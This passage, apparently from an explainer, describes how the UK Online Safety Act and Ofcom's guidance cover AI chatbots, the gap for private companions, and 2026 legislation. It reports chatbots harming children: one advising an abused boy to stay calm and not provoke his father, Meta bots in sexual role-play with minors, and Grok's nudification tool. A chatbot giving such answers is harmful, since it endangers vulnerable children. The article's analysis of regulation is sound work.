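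A new duty would also suit the ChatGPT case better. The 12-year-old was worried by an answer that the model had produced only for her, so there was no upload for a platform to moderate. Testing a chatbot before release could at least show how it responds when a child asks about her mental health.

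## Which AI chatbots and tools does the Act cover?

The Online Safety Act covers an AI chatbot if it lets users share content with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. The Act has no separate category for AI chatbots, so it doesn't apply to one that does none of these things, even if many children use it. Ofcom explained what the Act covers in an open letter in November 2024, but didn't publish a list of what it leaves out until December 2025.

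### The open letter of November 2024

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) appeared on 8 November, nearly four months after the NSPCC answered the children's consultation. It followed several incidents, including the death of an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had also made "virtual clones" of real people, including two British teenagers: Molly Russell, who died at 14 after viewing material about suicide and self-harm on social media, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16 by two other teenagers.

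According to the letter, a site or app is a user-to-user service if users can share a chatbot's output with other users, for example in a group chat that includes the bot, or if they can create chatbots and make them available to others. When someone posts AI-generated text, images, audio or video on a user-to-user service, Ofcom treats it the same way as human-made content, whether the user made it there or elsewhere.

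The Act can also cover generative AI tools when users share nothing. A tool that lets people search more than one website or database is a search service, whether it adds to an existing search engine or puts live results into its own answers. If a site or app includes AI tools that can generate pornographic material, its provider must use "highly effective age assurance", meaning reliable checks that keep children out.

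Providers of user-to-user and search services have the wider duties to assess and reduce risks and to let users report content. The letter listed measures in Ofcom's draft codes that would help:

- a named person who is accountable for compliance
- content moderation that quickly takes down illegal posts and protects children from harmful ones
- enough moderators, with good training
- highly effective age checks where a platform allows the content most harmful to children
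- reporting and complaints systems that people can easily find and use

Ofcom designed these measures for platforms where people post content. Taking down a post protects everyone who hasn't seen it yet, but a chatbot's reply reaches the child as soon as the model produces it. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm analysis, describes takedown and complaints systems as poorly tailored to chatbots and almost certainly insufficient.

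### Three services that the Act covers

A site is a user-to-user service if it lets users publish AI characters they have written and talk to characters published by others, because one user's creation reaches another. Ofcom also counts the text a character produces as user-generated content, even though a model writes the words. Winston Taylor explains that section 55 of the Act supports this, because it includes content that a user generates with software or an automated tool. If a character encourages a child to stop eating, the provider has to treat that text much as it would a post that did the same.

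It is harder to say when a character's output is illegal. Many offences depend on what somebody intended, and a model has no obvious intention. The company and the user who wrote the character may not have foreseen the reply. Under the Act, content from a bot can amount to an offence, but the Act doesn't specify whose intention counts. The test for content that is harmful to children is its effect on the child, so this problem doesn't arise there.

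The company may also have written some of the library's characters itself. On Winston Taylor's reading, the duty to act on content doesn't cover what those characters produce, because no user generated it. So if a company-written character and a user-written one sent a child the same message, only the message from the user-written character would trigger the duty.

An assistant with live web search is a search service. Ofcom gives the example of a tool that answers a health question with results from advice websites and patients' forums, and its 2025 paper on AI search named ChatGPT as an AI search chatbot. But such an assistant can also answer from its model alone, without searching. Those answers don't obviously count as search results, which the Act defines as content that a search engine presents in response to a search request. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, considers that the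 Act generally doesn't cover images and videos that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic.

A 12-year-old contacted Childline about ChatGPT's answer on her mental health. Whether the Act applied to that answer could depend on whether ChatGPT had searched the web first, which she would have had no reason to notice. It is also unclear whether a company that relies on another company's search engine has enough control over the search to count as a search provider. Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director for online safety strategy delivery, described the regulator's approach to chatbots as "case by case", according to the regulatory news service MLex.

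The third service is a pornographic image generator, which comes under the Act even if its users can't share anything or search the web. Its provider must check ages under Part 5 of the Act, which covers pornographic images, video and audio, but not text alone. If the generator has no sharing or search, the provider must keep children out but doesn't have to assess the risk that adults will use it to make CSAM, even though making such images is a crime.

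This limit became clear in early 2026 with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in February not to investigate xAI over the standalone Grok app, but continued its investigation into the social media platform X. Stephenson Harwood reports that Ofcom acknowledged it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's "nudification tool".

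### Why a private companion is the hard case

The Act doesn't apply to an app that gives each user a single AI companion if users can't share their conversations and the app can't search the web or generate pornography. Such an app isn't a user-to-user service, because no other user can encounter what the person and the model write, and without web search it isn't a search service. Winston Taylor puts Replika, which offers an AI girlfriend, in this position and compares it to a game in which players never meet.

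On 18 December 2025, Ofcom confirmed in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act doesn't cover chatbots that only let people interact with the chatbot itself, don't search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot apparently must meet all three conditions to be outside the Act. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was up to government and Parliament. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) concludes that many standalone chatbots fall outside the regime.

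Private companion chatbots are a hard case because the danger to a child doesn't depend on the features that determine whether the Act applies. The teenager in Ofcom's letter had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and a private companion can hold the same kind of conversation. The Act applies if another user wrote and published the character, but it may not if the company wrote it and keeps every conversation private. A company could take its app outside the Act by removing a sharing feature, without changing a child's conversations.

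The Act's pornography rules cover some AI companions. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, whose AI companion service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). The investigation concerned age checks, which can keep children away from a companion but don't make its conversations safer.

### Was Ofcom unclear?

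In April 2025 Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, called Ofcom's response to chatbot risks "muddled and confused". He was reacting to a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. Burrows said Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's illegal content duties, and that it should stop "dodging the question" if there were loopholes.

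The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is 'muddled and confused', charity warns* also reports that Bunting told MPs the Act treated illegal or harmful AI content like any other content. He acknowledged that the legal position on some of the technology was "not entirely clear". He said Ofcom thought the Act covered chatbots and character services in some circumstances, but probably not when a user was merely chatting with a bot. Ofcom would be happy to help government and Parliament build on the legislation, he said.

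Burrows had a good point, because the open letter set out which services the Act covers but didn't explain what happens when a social media company's own chatbot sends a harmful message. That was the problem with Meta, and more than a year after the letter, Winston Taylor still treated the question as open. Ofcom could also have published its list of exclusions much sooner, but the list would not have closed the gap, because the Act itself sets the limits.

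### How many children use chatbots for company?

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, suggests that companionship is a minority but not rare use of chatbots. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81% of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those, 53% had used one for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Children could give more than one reason.

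Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% figure only for ages 11 to 17. It also reports that 64% of adults had used a chatbot and that 35% of the children who used them did so daily. If the 81% applies to the whole age range, about 7% of children online had used a chatbot for company. This doesn't show how many used a service outside the Act, since a child can use the same assistant for company and homework.

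Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on the same day. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. A companion can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, and the harm may lie in how the interaction develops over time. For example, a child might keep asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends and stop discussing them with the friends themselves, even if no single reply contains anything a moderator would remove. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens or how it affects children.

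If this concern is right, extending the existing content duties to private companions would deal with only part of the risk. Providers would also need to test long conversations.

### What the NSPCC said about the gap

In January 2025, the NSPCC (2025) proposed a statutory duty of care that would have avoided the problem of definitions. The duty would apply to companies because they make generative AI, so it could cover a private AI companion.

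In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring the remaining chatbots under the Act's illegal content rules, as part of a wider package on children's safety. In its press release, the NSPCC's chief executive, Chris Sherwood, welcomed the prime minister's promise to act quickly. According to the Christian charity CARE (2026), he also said the measures, if "delivered swiftly", would protect children far better than a blanket ban. Burrows, of the Molly Rose Foundation, welcomed the announcement too, but urged the prime minister to commit to a new Online Safety Act.

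Sherwood went further in *Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI* (The House, 2026), written the month after Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act. He called that Act an important start, but argued that the UK could not regulate AI "only at the point where it becomes criminal". One of his examples was a 16-year-old boy who told Childline that his father shouted at and kicked him. The boy had asked an AI for advice, and it told him to stay calm and not provoke his father. Sherwood called this advice dangerous and wrong, and said chatbots should direct children in distress to confidential support.

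This case is stronger than the one the NSPCC gave Ofcom in 2024, because the advice is plainly bad if the account is accurate. It also shows why a law limited to illegal content would not be enough, since advice to stay calm isn't obviously a crime.

After the government's consultation on children's online safety closed in May 2026, the NSPCC's *How can we help make children safe online?* repeated both concerns. The charity wanted "watertight" protection against illegal images from AI chatbots such as Grok, and wanted the government to make sure chatbots don't give children dangerous or misleading information.

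Unlike either piece, IWF's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a joint paper from child protection organisations, discusses which chatbots the Online Safety Act leaves out. It describes the Act's coverage of chatbots as "partial and uneven". It also calls for robust product testing and for chatbots to refer people who ask about their experience of abuse to urgent support.

### The law in December 2026

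In November 2025, a minister told MPs that the technology secretary had commissioned work on the gap, according to Westminster Brief. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which followed in the spring, created offences for AI tools designed to generate CSAM but didn't directly place new safety duties on chatbot companies. Instead, section 248 added section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State amend that Act by regulations.

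According to Winston Taylor, the regulations may impose illegal content duties on providers of AI services, extend the reporting of child sexual exploitation and abuse to AI-generated content, and give Ofcom more powers. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, regardless of how much of its content is AI-generated. This definition is wide enough to include a private AI companion. The minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed in a written answer on 5 June that the government would use these regulation-making powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the illegal content duties (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026).

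Later in June the UK government also promised to make chatbots keep under-18s away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots. Critics cited by the law firm CMS argue that the restriction may miss general companion apps, where children can become emotionally dependent or have intimate conversations with user-created characters.

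The next announcement, on nude images, came on 8 September, when Nandy (2026), in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, told Parliament that the government would introduce a law requiring major technology platforms to build protections into children's devices. It would also require apps that children use to stop them from accessing or sharing nudity. The full statement in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) doesn't mention chatbots. A device that blocks nude images might block those made by a chatbot, but it wouldn't stop a harmful text conversation.

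| Rule | Services affected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content and children's safety duties | Chatbots that are, or are part of, user-to-user or search services | In force since March and July 2025 |
| Age checks for pornography | AI tools that can generate pornographic images, video or audio | In force |
| Illegal content duties for other AI services | Potentially any chatbot, including private companions | Needs regulations under section 216A; progress report due by 31 December 2026 |
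| Keeping under-18s from sexually explicit features | Chatbots with features designed for this purpose | Announced in June 2026, not yet in force |
| Protection against nudity on devices | Major technology platforms | Needs a new Act |

In its *Fact sheet* (2026) on the government's wider plans, DCMS promises a first set of regulations by the end of the year and changes in spring 2027. The plans include the social media ban for under-16s.

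None of the pending rules in the table would clearly cover the advice that the 16-year-old boy received. If a chatbot answered him without searching the web or letting users share content, its provider would still have no duty under the Act to protect him from a lawful but dangerous answer. According to CMS, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, indicated in June that "wider measures" on chatbots were still to come and that ministers were weighing concerns about other services such as therapy apps.
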